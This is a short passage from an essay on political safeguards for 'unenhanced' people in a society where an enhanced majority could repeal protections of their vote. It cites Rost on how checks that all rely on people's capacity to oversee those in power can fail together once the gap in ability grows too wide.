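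The simplest way to defeat the rule would be to repeal it. If an ordinary law protects the unenhanced vote, 5.6 million people can outvote 4.4 million and abolish it. A constitution could require separate consent for repeal too, but somebody would have to enforce it against a majority that included most of the judges, engineers and soldiers. Rost warns that seemingly independent checks can fail together when they all depend on people's ability to oversee those in power. The unenhanced need that ability to question reviewers, brief custodians, recognise a disguised step towards succession and notice that someone has rewritten the rules. If the gap in ability grows too wide, they could lose all these protections at once, even if the protections all remained in law.
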